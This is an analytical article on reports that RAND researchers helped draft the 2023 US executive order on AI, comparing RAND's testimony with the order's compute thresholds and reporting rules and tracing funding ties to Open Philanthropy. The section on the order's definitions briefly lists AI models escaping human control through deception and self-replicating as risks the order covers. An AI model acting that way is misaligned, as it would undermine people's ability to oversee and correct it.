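# RAND's reported role in drafting the October 2023 US executive order on AI

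## What Politico reported, and how RAND and the White House answered

In December 2023, Politico reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, had helped write parts of President Joe Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence (AI). The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, linked their work to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and to gifts from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement. RAND has since confirmed that its researchers gave officials advice that contributed to the order. The disagreement is over how much they did and whether any of it was wrong.

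### The order, RAND, Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order set federal policy on AI in areas from civil rights and workers' interests to national security, and gave government agencies a long list of tasks. Section 4, on safety and security, contained the reporting rules at the centre of the Politico story. These applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable AI model that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. If training used more than a set amount of computation, the company had to tell the government about its training runs and safety tests, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run it), and how it protected those weights. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January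 2025, within hours of taking office.

RAND is a nonprofit that began as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent corporation in 1948. It runs federally funded research centres and received $328 million of its $514 million in revenue from the federal government in the 2024 fiscal year. Matheny led technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before taking over at RAND, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview marking his first year in the post.

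Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It used that name throughout the period in dispute and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026).

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI, and critics quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat argue that this takes attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Since 2023, the label has been used more as a political attack. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that leading figures in the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name in September 2026.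 *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited critics who said these attacks distracted from growing public concern about AI risk.

### How outsiders come to work on an executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal government, and it needs no vote in Congress. White House staff normally write it with the agencies that will carry it out. The Office of Management and Budget circulates drafts for comment, and Justice Department lawyers check the text's form and legality before the president signs. Because many people alter the wording and only the president's name goes on the finished document, it is hard for outsiders to establish who wrote a given clause.

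Officials seek outside help largely because they are short of technical knowledge. In a Statecraft interview about AI policy work in the Trump White House, one participant said many people have no ready-made concepts for reasoning about AI. A think tank that has spent months on a problem can supply those concepts quickly. According to the Washington Examiner, agencies can also borrow experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets them recruit directly from universities and think tanks for hard-to-fill posts, and the home institution typically keeps paying the person's salary and benefits.

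Section 2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* told agencies to take account, where feasible, of the views of industry, academics, civil society, labour unions and foreign allies when carrying out the order. The section does not identify whom the White House consulted while writing it.

### Bordelon's claims

Politico's central claim was that people at RAND had written text for the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, restated the claim in a letter to Matheny, which the committee released while Cruz was seeking information about RAND's role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and colleagues there gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. The scientist is Jeff Alstott,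 whom VentureBeat identifies by that title in its account of the article.

According to Cruz, Bordelon also reported that the RAND staff were particularly involved in crafting section 4 of the order, which contains the reporting rules. VentureBeat summarised the same article as maintaining that RAND researchers were "key policy influencers" behind the order's requirements. This is a weaker claim, because a person can influence a rule without writing any of it.

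Bordelon also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and he described Matheny and Alstott as well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House. These details explain why the article drew much more notice than a story about a think tank advising officials normally would, but they don't show whether RAND staff wrote any of section 4.

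Bordelon relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on an AI researcher whom the article did not name. The recording is the stronger evidence because it can show what a speaker told colleagues. It is weaker evidence of how much of RAND's wording went into the order, since someone addressing a staff meeting may overstate the organisation's part in a success or may not know the details. The researcher might know those details, but readers cannot judge how close that person was to the drafting or what stake they had in it.

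Cruz mentions neither the recording nor the researcher in his letter. He produced no witness or document of his own on the drafting, though he compared the order with a RAND official's testimony to Congress. He also opposed the order, which he called a plan to control AI development and to decide what content Americans could see. His letter is a useful record of what Politico had reported, with a footnote for each claim, but it does not independently confirm any of it.

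### "Recommended", "assisted" and "drafted"

Much of the argument is about whether RAND recommended provisions, assisted officials or drafted text. Recommending means telling officials what a policy should contain, as researchers do in reports and hearings. Assisting can mean almost anything, from answering a technical question by phone to editing a document line by line. Drafting means writing sentences that officials can put into the order.

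Drafting and recommending overlap in practice. If a researcher sends the White House two pages that set out a reporting duty as a legal clause, a reporter can fairly call them a draft. The researcher's employer can fairly call them an initial recommendation, since the White House was free to change or discard them. The two can therefore dispute the label for years without disagreeing about the facts, and the way to end the dispute would be to publish the pages.

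Later coverage made RAND's role even less clear. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* says RAND helped to "consult and guide" the order, a phrase that would cover all three verbs. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* cites Politico as reporting that RAND officials "were involved in writing" it. Neither phrase shows whether RAND wrote a paragraph or a whole subsection. The only measure in Cruz's restatement is the word "substantial", which doesn't settle the question either, since a long draft can lose most of its content in review.

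### RAND's answers

Matheny's own reported words come closest to confirming RAND's role. Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted", days before Biden signed the order, that RAND assisted the White House in drafting it. "Admitted" is a critic's word, and "openly" is an odd way to describe remarks at an internal meeting, if that is where he spoke. Still, "assisted in drafting" goes further than offering research that officials might or might not read, because it means RAND took part in the drafting process. It leaves open whether RAND commented on the White House's wording or supplied wording of its own.

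A RAND spokesperson then gave a narrower account, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. This account also comes from Cruz's letter, where he describes it as an attempt to "minimize" the work. It implies that RAND contributed early, before the White House and the agencies had settled the text, and did not write the order as a whole. But Politico's claim, as Cruz relayed it, concerned section 4 in particular rather than the whole order, and written recommendations for some provisions of that section would be consistent with it.

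In 2025 a spokesperson addressed the matter again, telling Fox News that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had "no role" in crafting the order. The spokesperson said RAND's researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis" to inform it, in response to requests from policymakers. The distinction between Matheny and his staff, and the point that the government had asked for the help, were both absent from the earlier account as Cruz gave it.

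The later statement does not contradict Matheny's earlier acknowledgement, because a chief executive can tell colleagues that the organisation helped with a project in which he took no part. It does count against the idea that Matheny himself shaped the text, which is one way to read the Politico story. It is less informative about RAND's role than the earlier statement, because "expertise and analysis" is vaguer than "recommendations", which at least implies that RAND was telling the White House what to do. Neither statement, as reported, confirms or denies that RAND researchers sent the White House written text.

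The spokesperson also addressed the suspicion behind the story, that RAND's leadership had turned the organisation towards the concerns of effective altruists. The Daily Beast reported that people within RAND had made the same accusation. The spokesperson told Fox News that AI as an "existential threat" was "not the lens" through which RAND approaches the subject, and that its researchers look at opportunities as well as dangers.

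### Alstott and the March 2024 panel

Alstott is the RAND researcher whose account would matter most. Cruz's letter cites both the Politico article and a March 2024 question-and-answer piece with RAND experts in one footnote, to support a sentence about "substantial" drafts. A reader could infer that Alstott had confirmed the drafting in a RAND publication.

The published accounts of the discussion do not support that. RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a newsletter summary of the panel, reports that Alstott discussed biological weapons and said the resurrection of smallpox was among the risks that kept him up at night. He said that the main barriers to making such weapons had been information and knowledge, and that "AI could close the knowledge gap." The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, a longer report of the same event, adds that he saw the same pattern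 with chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Neither account mentions him saying anything about the order. Cruz most likely cited The Debrief's piece only to identify Alstott, whom it introduces as a senior information scientist and director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy.

The panel offers some evidence of RAND's outlook. Alstott's worries were of the kind that the order's category of dual-use foundation models was meant to address. This makes him a natural person for the White House to have consulted on section 4, but it is far from proof that he wrote it. The panellists disagreed about whether AI threatened humanity's future. Alstott and Benjamin Boudreaux thought it did, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not regard it as an irreversible threat, and Edward Geist was unsure. Five panellists cannot represent a staff of about 2,000, but their disagreement fits the spokesperson's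 description of researchers taking a broad look at AI better than it fits the picture of an organisation with one agenda.

### Nevo's objections

Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Meselson Center, which works on risks from biological threats and emerging technologies, gave the fullest defence of RAND. VentureBeat had interviewed him about a RAND report on protecting model weights for an article published the day before Politico's, and contacted him again after Politico's came out.

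Nevo complained that Bordelon had written "with a conspiratorial tone" that implied misconduct. He said RAND had provided research and analysis to policymakers for many decades: "It is literally what we do." This is a convincing reply to the suggestion that contact between RAND and the White House was improper in itself, since an organisation that gets most of its revenue from the federal government will be in regular touch with federal officials. It is a weaker reply to Bordelon's more specific charge, which concerned written drafts of a legal instrument. Nevo did not say whether those were also part of RAND's ordinary work.

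He gave a similar answer about effective altruism. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. This explains many of the personal connections without any coordinated plan. It would not reassure anyone worried that one school of thought had supplied most of the available experts. The VentureBeat writer made roughly that point in reply, arguing that the beliefs of people who shape AI security policy should be open to public scrutiny.

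Nevo said that neither he nor the Meselson Center had been directly involved in the order or had known about it. He said their work had no effect on its security rules but may have indirectly influenced other parts. He pointed out that the provisions on protecting model weights were already among the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies months before his team's report.

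There is no reason to doubt Nevo's statement, but it covers only a small part of RAND. He described his centre as the youngest at RAND and one of the smallest, with a handful of researchers, while Alstott ran a different centre. Nevo's centre was not completely separate from the rest of RAND, since Nevo, Alstott and Matheny were among the five people who wrote the report on model weights. Nevo could speak for his own centre's work, but his statement does not cover what Alstott and Matheny did in their other roles.

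His point about the voluntary commitments is valid but limited. If the companies had already agreed to protect their weights, the idea cannot have originated with RAND's report. But the commitments were not binding, and the order made reporting on the subject a legal duty. We can't tell who drafted that requirement from the fact that the idea was older.

### The White House

VentureBeat, Fox News and Cruz all discuss Politico's account of the drafting, but none of them includes a reply from the Biden White House, so it is unclear whether officials accepted the account, disputed it or were ever asked about it. All the responses in this coverage come from RAND's side, and none of it includes an account from the officials who received RAND's material of what they asked for or how much of it they used.

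## RAND's published proposals compared with the order's text

The best available check on RAND's influence is to compare its researchers' public proposals from 2023 with the order Biden signed. Both are specific enough to compare clause by clause.

### The reporting rules in section 4.2

The rules depend on how the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters (learned numbers, including its weights) and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

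The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards against misuse would not exempt a model from the definition.

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing such a model or had shown that it intended to. The reports had to cover the model weights and their protection, current and planned training, the physical and cyber protections around that training, the company's measures to meet safety objectives, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to make a system fail or do harm.

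The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power.

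Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, so a company planning a training run needed a simpler way to tell whether the rules applied. The order supplied one in the form of compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which the legal duty begins. It measured computation in operations, each of which is one arithmetic step by a computer. Commerce was to set the technical conditions and keep them up to date, and until it did so these figures applied:

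- 10^26 operations for any model;
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- 10^20 operations per second, at theoretical maximum, for a cluster in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

### What the thresholds meant in practice

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens, therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26.

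At peak speed, a cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second could perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs do not reach peak speed. At 40% of peak, the run would take about 29 days.

The leading AI chips of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster at the threshold would hold about 100,000 of them. The order did not specify a level of precision, and the same chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so by that measure 50,000 would reach the threshold. Either way, the threshold applied only to very large facilities. A company with 40,000 chips running at peak speed could train a 10^26-operation model in about a month, and it would have to report the model but not the cluster.

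The biological threshold was much stricter, at 10^23 operations. A cluster of 1,000 chips could reach it in about 28 hours at peak speed, so the rule could apply to developers far smaller than the leading AI companies.

### RAND's testimony, March to September 2023

RAND's public proposals became more specific during 2023. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, presented on 8 March, Matheny (2023) advised a Senate committee to treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure that someone could steal or subvert. He suggested that the government consider requirements to track where the hardware went and how it was used. He gave no threshold for these requirements and named no law that would allow them.

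On 19 April, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters. He also wanted the Defense Department's contracts with AI developers and cloud-computing companies to include security requirements and know-your-customer rules, which require a supplier to check who its customers are.

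On 22 June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the reporting proposal to a House committee without naming the Defense Production Act. He kept the thresholds for chips and parameters but set the one for training at 10^26 operations. The written copy drops the superscript and prints "1026", but the hearing transcript, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records him saying "10 to the 26th operations". The change from April may be smaller than it looks, because April's threshold of 10^27 bit operations is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations if a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations.

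Alstott (2023) gave the fullest version in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, which made six proposals to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. He raised the threshold for clusters to 10,000 chips, left out the parameter count and kept 10^26 operations, which he described as several times larger than any earlier AI system. He also went well beyond reporting by proposing an independent assessment of the most powerful models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, with the possibility of holding back a model that failed.

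### Whether the order "captures all six"

In his letter to Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. In a footnote, he tells readers to compare Alstott's testimony with the order, but he does not match any proposal to a clause. The table below matches the proposals to clauses.

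| Alstott's proposal | Closest clause | Kept | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 chips report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | 4.2(a)(ii), 4.2(b)–(d) | Reporting of clusters | Threshold about ten times higher; no duty to secure the cluster; customer checks for foreign persons only |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must maintain security during and after training | 4.2(a)(i)(A)–(B), 4.2(b)(i) | The 10^26 figure; reports on security measures | The duty to have adequate security |
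| Independent assessment before, during and after training, with power to hold a model back | 4.1(a)(ii), 4.2(a)(i)(C) | Testing guidelines; reports of red-team results | The independent assessor; the fixed stages; the power to hold back |
| Safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | None; 8(b)(iv) covers healthcare only | Nothing general | The whole proposal |
| Customer checks by sellers of gene synthesis services and machines | 4.4(b)(i)(B) | Standards for screening customers | Compulsion; explicit coverage of benchtop machines and cloud laboratories |
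| Screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | 4.4(b)(i)–(iv) | Screening standards; a continuing process for identifying dangerous sequences | A general legal duty to screen; the length threshold |

The order does not include all six proposals, because it has no safe harbour for AI developers in general. Alstott wanted one so that companies and public bodies could tell one another about problems in their AI systems and work on solutions. The closest provision in the order is a programme, run with existing patient safety organisations, for recording clinical errors caused by AI in healthcare.

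Alstott had asked for a requirement that developers keep their models from being stolen or leaked. Section 4.2 of the order instead required companies to report how they protected their models, so a company with weak defences around its weights could comply by accurately reporting that they were weak. The government would have learned from these reports where the dangers were, and companies might have improved their security to avoid sending in an embarrassing one.

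The order differed most from his plan on independent assessment. It left companies to report on their own models, and section 4.2 did not allow Commerce to delay a training run or block a release. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company that had run no red-team tests would not have had to report any results.

The reason for the omission may have been legal, since a president can direct agencies to use powers they already have but cannot create new ones by executive order. At the September hearing, Alstott said the government should be able to give a model "a green light or a red light" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He added that no part of government had clear authority over an AI system that would predictably get millions of people killed, and he left it to Congress to decide where to put that authority. The omission is therefore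 weak evidence that the White House disagreed with him. Section 4.4 also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training, release and use of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, so the White House was at least asking for advice about the kind of controls he wanted.

The order included only part of the proposed customer checks on cloud computing. Matheny had wanted cloud companies with federal contracts to screen all customers before they trained large models, and Alstott had wanted checks on anyone running a very large computation. The order directed Commerce to propose regulations covering only foreign customers. Even these had a gap at first, because the interim test applied only when a model needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer could avoid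 it by renting a smaller cluster for longer. This part of section 4.2 also had an obvious older source in Executive Order 13984, which addressed foreign cyberattackers' use of American cloud services and was issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term.

The order came closest to Alstott's purpose on gene synthesis. It told the White House science office to create a framework for identifying dangerous sequences, screening customers and reporting suspicious activity. The framework would only "encourage" sellers to take part, but federal agencies would require the life-sciences researchers they funded to buy from sellers that followed it. A company that sold only to privately funded customers could still have ignored the framework. The order went further than Alstott in one respect, by telling the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test the screening systems.

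The order dealt with the subjects of five of the six proposals, so Cruz's claim is roughly right if that is all "captures" means, but wrong if he meant that the order adopted them. The order adopted only the duty to report large clusters in much the form Alstott had proposed, and applied it to far fewer clusters.

The six proposals also correspond to a small part of the order, which directed more than 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Section 4.2 includes features that appear in none of the four RAND testimonies, such as the biological threshold, the network speed and the test for self-replication. These may have come from unpublished RAND advice, or equally from officials or other outsiders.

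### Other places the ideas could have come from

RAND was one of several organisations proposing rules of this kind in 2023. The voluntary commitments that Nevo cited date from 21 July, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented them under the headings of safety, security and trust. Williams Mullen's *White House Announces Voluntary Commitments from AI Companies* (2023), a law firm summary, lists protecting model weights, independent testing before release, and sharing information about risks with governments and other companies. The commitments cover much of what section 4.2 made companies report.

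The people writing the order knew about the commitments, since in section 11 they told officials to encourage other countries to support similar ones. The White House said in the heading of its announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that the administration was developing an executive order, so work on the order was under way about two months before Alstott testified.

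Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published an earlier list on 17 April 2023. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* proposed strict security and testing requirements for the most advanced models, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, and an antitrust safe harbour so that companies could work together on safety. Its first idea, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), was to control exports of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example the amount $1 billion could buy at the time.

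That threshold was much higher than the order's, which was 10^26 operations. A run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips working at 40% of peak speed, and would cost about $140 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour.

Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas were his own and not Open Philanthropy's. His list is still an awkward alternative source for RAND's defenders to cite, because critics see Open Philanthropy as the common influence on all these proposals. The dates don't show who influenced whom. Matheny suggested tracking hardware almost six weeks before Muehlhauser published, and proposed reporting thresholds two days after. The order left out the safe harbour, which both Muehlhauser and Alstott wanted in some form.

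In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting requirements for their developers, and ways to enforce the standards. They came from more than 20 institutions, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Centre for the Governance of AI, but not RAND. So people at some of the companies that would have to file reports under the order had already publicly supported a reporting system.

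Many people were making similar proposals, so a shared idea is poor evidence of who wrote a clause. The 10^26 figure is somewhat better evidence because it is so specific. But it is also a round number just above the training compute of the largest models of the time, and anyone who wanted to cover only the next generation of models might have chosen it. The White House could also have taken it from Matheny's testimony without speaking to anyone at RAND. And if RAND staff were already advising officials in September, Alstott's proposals could partly reflect what he knew of the draft.

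The closest match, which Cruz's footnote does not cite, is Matheny's April proposal to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters and training runs. He made it more than six months before the order, and section 4.2 relies on the same law. Together with the 10^26 figure he gave in June, this makes it likely that RAND's ideas reached the people writing the order, whether through public testimony, private advice or written drafts. The wording doesn't show which, because the testimonies and the order share subjects and numbers but no distinctive sentences.

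## The people and money linking RAND, the White House and Open Philanthropy

When RAND researchers advised the White House in 2023, Matheny and Alstott were both at RAND and had recently worked on technology policy at the White House. Some of RAND's work on the subject was paid for by Open Philanthropy, whose main funder had also invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and was likely to be covered by the order's reporting rules.

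### Matheny and Alstott

In 2009, after studying threats to human survival at Oxford University, Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American intelligence agencies. He rose from programme manager to director. In 2019 he became founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank.

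Jason Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, he was a deputy assistant to the president, coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and was the deputy responsible for national security in the White House science office. He took over at RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a career summary that accompanied his House testimony.

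Alstott worked for three of the same employers. At IARPA he managed research on AI, biosecurity and forecasting, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott*. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a profile from an AI conference in Singapore, lists two White House posts, one at the National Security Council and one in the science office, where he was assistant director for technology competition and risks. Politico, as quoted by VentureBeat, reported that he moved to RAND in 2022. He became the founding director of RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy.

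Neither man was a White House official while the order was being drafted in 2023. Matheny had left 16 months before Biden signed it. Their old jobs still mattered because they knew how the White House handled technology policy and who worked on it, and officials who wanted technical advice already knew them. Their concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks could plausibly have come from their time at IARPA, as well as from the effective altruism that Politico emphasised.

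### Ben Buchanan's move from Georgetown

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan to help with the administration's AI policy. Buchanan directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, and Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to borrow him from Georgetown. Critics objected because Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, which was nearly all of CSET's funding.

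Cruz had complained about such loans in a letter excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024), calling the Act an attractive way for agencies "to obtain talent at no cost while avoiding oversight and transparency." The complaint about cost does not fit Buchanan's case. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than Open Philanthropy. Cruz's complaint about transparency was stronger, since agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, and the terms of Buchanan's came out only through a records request.

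Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The Examiner credits Buchanan with a leading role in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, but does not connect him with the order. He was hired to help craft AI policy, so he may well have worked on the order. If he did, RAND's advice could have gone to an official whom RAND's chief executive had recruited. The documents concern the terms of his employment and do not show whether this happened.

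### Matheny's seats at Anthropic and Horizon

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in September 2023, named Matheny as one of five initial trustees with one-year terms.

A year later, in the letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz told Matheny "you are one of five members" of the trust. The claim was about nine months out of date, and Cruz's footnote cites only the 2023 announcement. VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023. Anthropic has since stated on its website that he stepped down that month "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. A comment under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024)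 reproduces Anthropic's statement.

Despite Cruz's mistake, there is still a question about a conflict of interest, because Matheny was an Anthropic trustee on the day Biden signed the order. He had no financial interest in Anthropic, but he shared responsibility for overseeing a company that the reporting rules could cover while his own staff were advising on the order. In explaining his departure, Anthropic effectively acknowledged that the two jobs might conflict. This makes RAND's later statement that he had no role in crafting the order more important because, if true, it means he stayed out of the work most likely to cause a conflict.

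Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND, with funding from Open Philanthropy. He cited Horizon's website, with a footnote giving the date of the letter as the date of his last visit. The claim is probably right for September 2024, but the citation doesn't show whether Matheny was on the board a year earlier. Cruz also linked RAND to OpenAI through Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND who had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023, but he did not claim that she had worked on the order.

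### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

The gifts are on public record, mostly on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. Good Ventures lists the 2023 gifts on *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and those from later years on *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the July 2024 gift. Matheny decided how to spend each gift.

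| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme; a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training; the research fund; the Pardee RAND Graduate School; a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training; the research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
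| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

These grants total $32 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $14 million for biosecurity, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion, which brings the total under his leadership to at least $46 million.

Press reports and politicians have used smaller figures because they counted fewer gifts. Cruz's $16 million is the sum of the two gifts in 2023, and his footnote cites the pages for both. Politico's "more than $15 million" is consistent with the same two gifts. A figure of $25 million also circulates. It must include something else, which can't be identified from the amounts alone because two combinations come to $24.5 million: the October 2023 gift plus the biosecurity gift, and the two 2023 gifts in the table plus those of April and August 2024.

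Cruz wrote that the $16 million was to advance RAND's "work on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence," a description that uses the name of the Open Philanthropy programme that made the gifts. The money had broader uses, and part of the October funding went to research on China and to RAND's graduate school.

RAND's annual revenue was over $350 million at the time, according to ChinaTalk, so Open Philanthropy's $16 million in gifts equaled at most about 4.6% of one year's revenue. The gifts equaled about 3.1% of RAND's larger revenue in the 2024 fiscal year. The yearly share would be lower if RAND spread the money over several years. CSET, by contrast, depended on Open Philanthropy for almost all its funding.

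These percentages understate the gifts' importance. Much of RAND's income comes from clients who want a particular question answered, whereas Matheny could spend this money as he saw fit. He told ChinaTalk that RAND had at least as much unconstrained funding, in absolute terms, as CSET or the early RAND had. He credited foundations, along with ambitious projects for sponsors such as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Open Philanthropy's share of that flexible money must have been well above 4.6%.

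The grant page gives only October as the date of the larger 2023 gift. The award probably came before Biden signed the order on October 30, but either way it came too late to pay for most of RAND's advice. The White House was already working on an order in July, and Alstott had presented his proposals to Congress in September.

The April gift is a more likely source. It set up a fund for research that policymakers needed for decisions about emerging technology, a purpose that fits advising the White House. But the grant pages do not mention the order or show that the fund paid for Alstott's time. The gift for the centre he founded came ten months after the signing.

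### Did the money steer RAND's work?

In a 2024 letter quoted by the Examiner, Cruz claimed that large AI companies were using outside-funded staff to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda". In his letter to Matheny, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This was wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

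However, Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both 2023 gifts in the table, was on Anthropic's board until 2024, when he left to focus on Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. VentureBeat noted that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

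These connections gave people around Open Philanthropy reasons to care how Anthropic fared, but it is hard to see how the reporting rules would have protected the company from competition. Anthropic would have had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a requirement that would not have affected start-ups unable to afford a training run of that size. The much lower threshold for biological models did affect smaller developers, but few of them competed with Anthropic.

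The argument that the money steered RAND towards catastrophic risk is stronger, because it does not require anyone to seek a profit or take instructions. A donor who thinks catastrophic risk is neglected funds a research leader who agrees, and that leader uses the money to hire and train people and decides what they study. When officials urgently need technical help, they find many experts on AI-assisted weapons and fewer on bias or working conditions.

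Some of this fits what happened. Open Philanthropy said it made the April 2023 gift because it was "impressed with Matheny's past work" at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Both 2023 gifts supported training, probably including the fellowship that Matheny described to ChinaTalk. Fellows could decide how to spend about 80% of their time and spent the rest on analysis for policymakers. In the same interview he quoted the saying "personnel is policy", though he was talking about what makes an organisation succeed, not about placing people in government. However, the order covered civil rights and workers at length, so officials were evidently not listening only to people worried about catastrophe.

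Matheny defended RAND's independence by saying that a sponsor owns the question but "We own the results." He said RAND often challenged sponsors' questions and persuaded sponsors to change them perhaps a third of the time. This is a good answer to the claim that donors buy conclusions. It is less useful against the argument that donors steer research by choosing the questions, because Matheny accepted that the sponsor normally has the final say on those.

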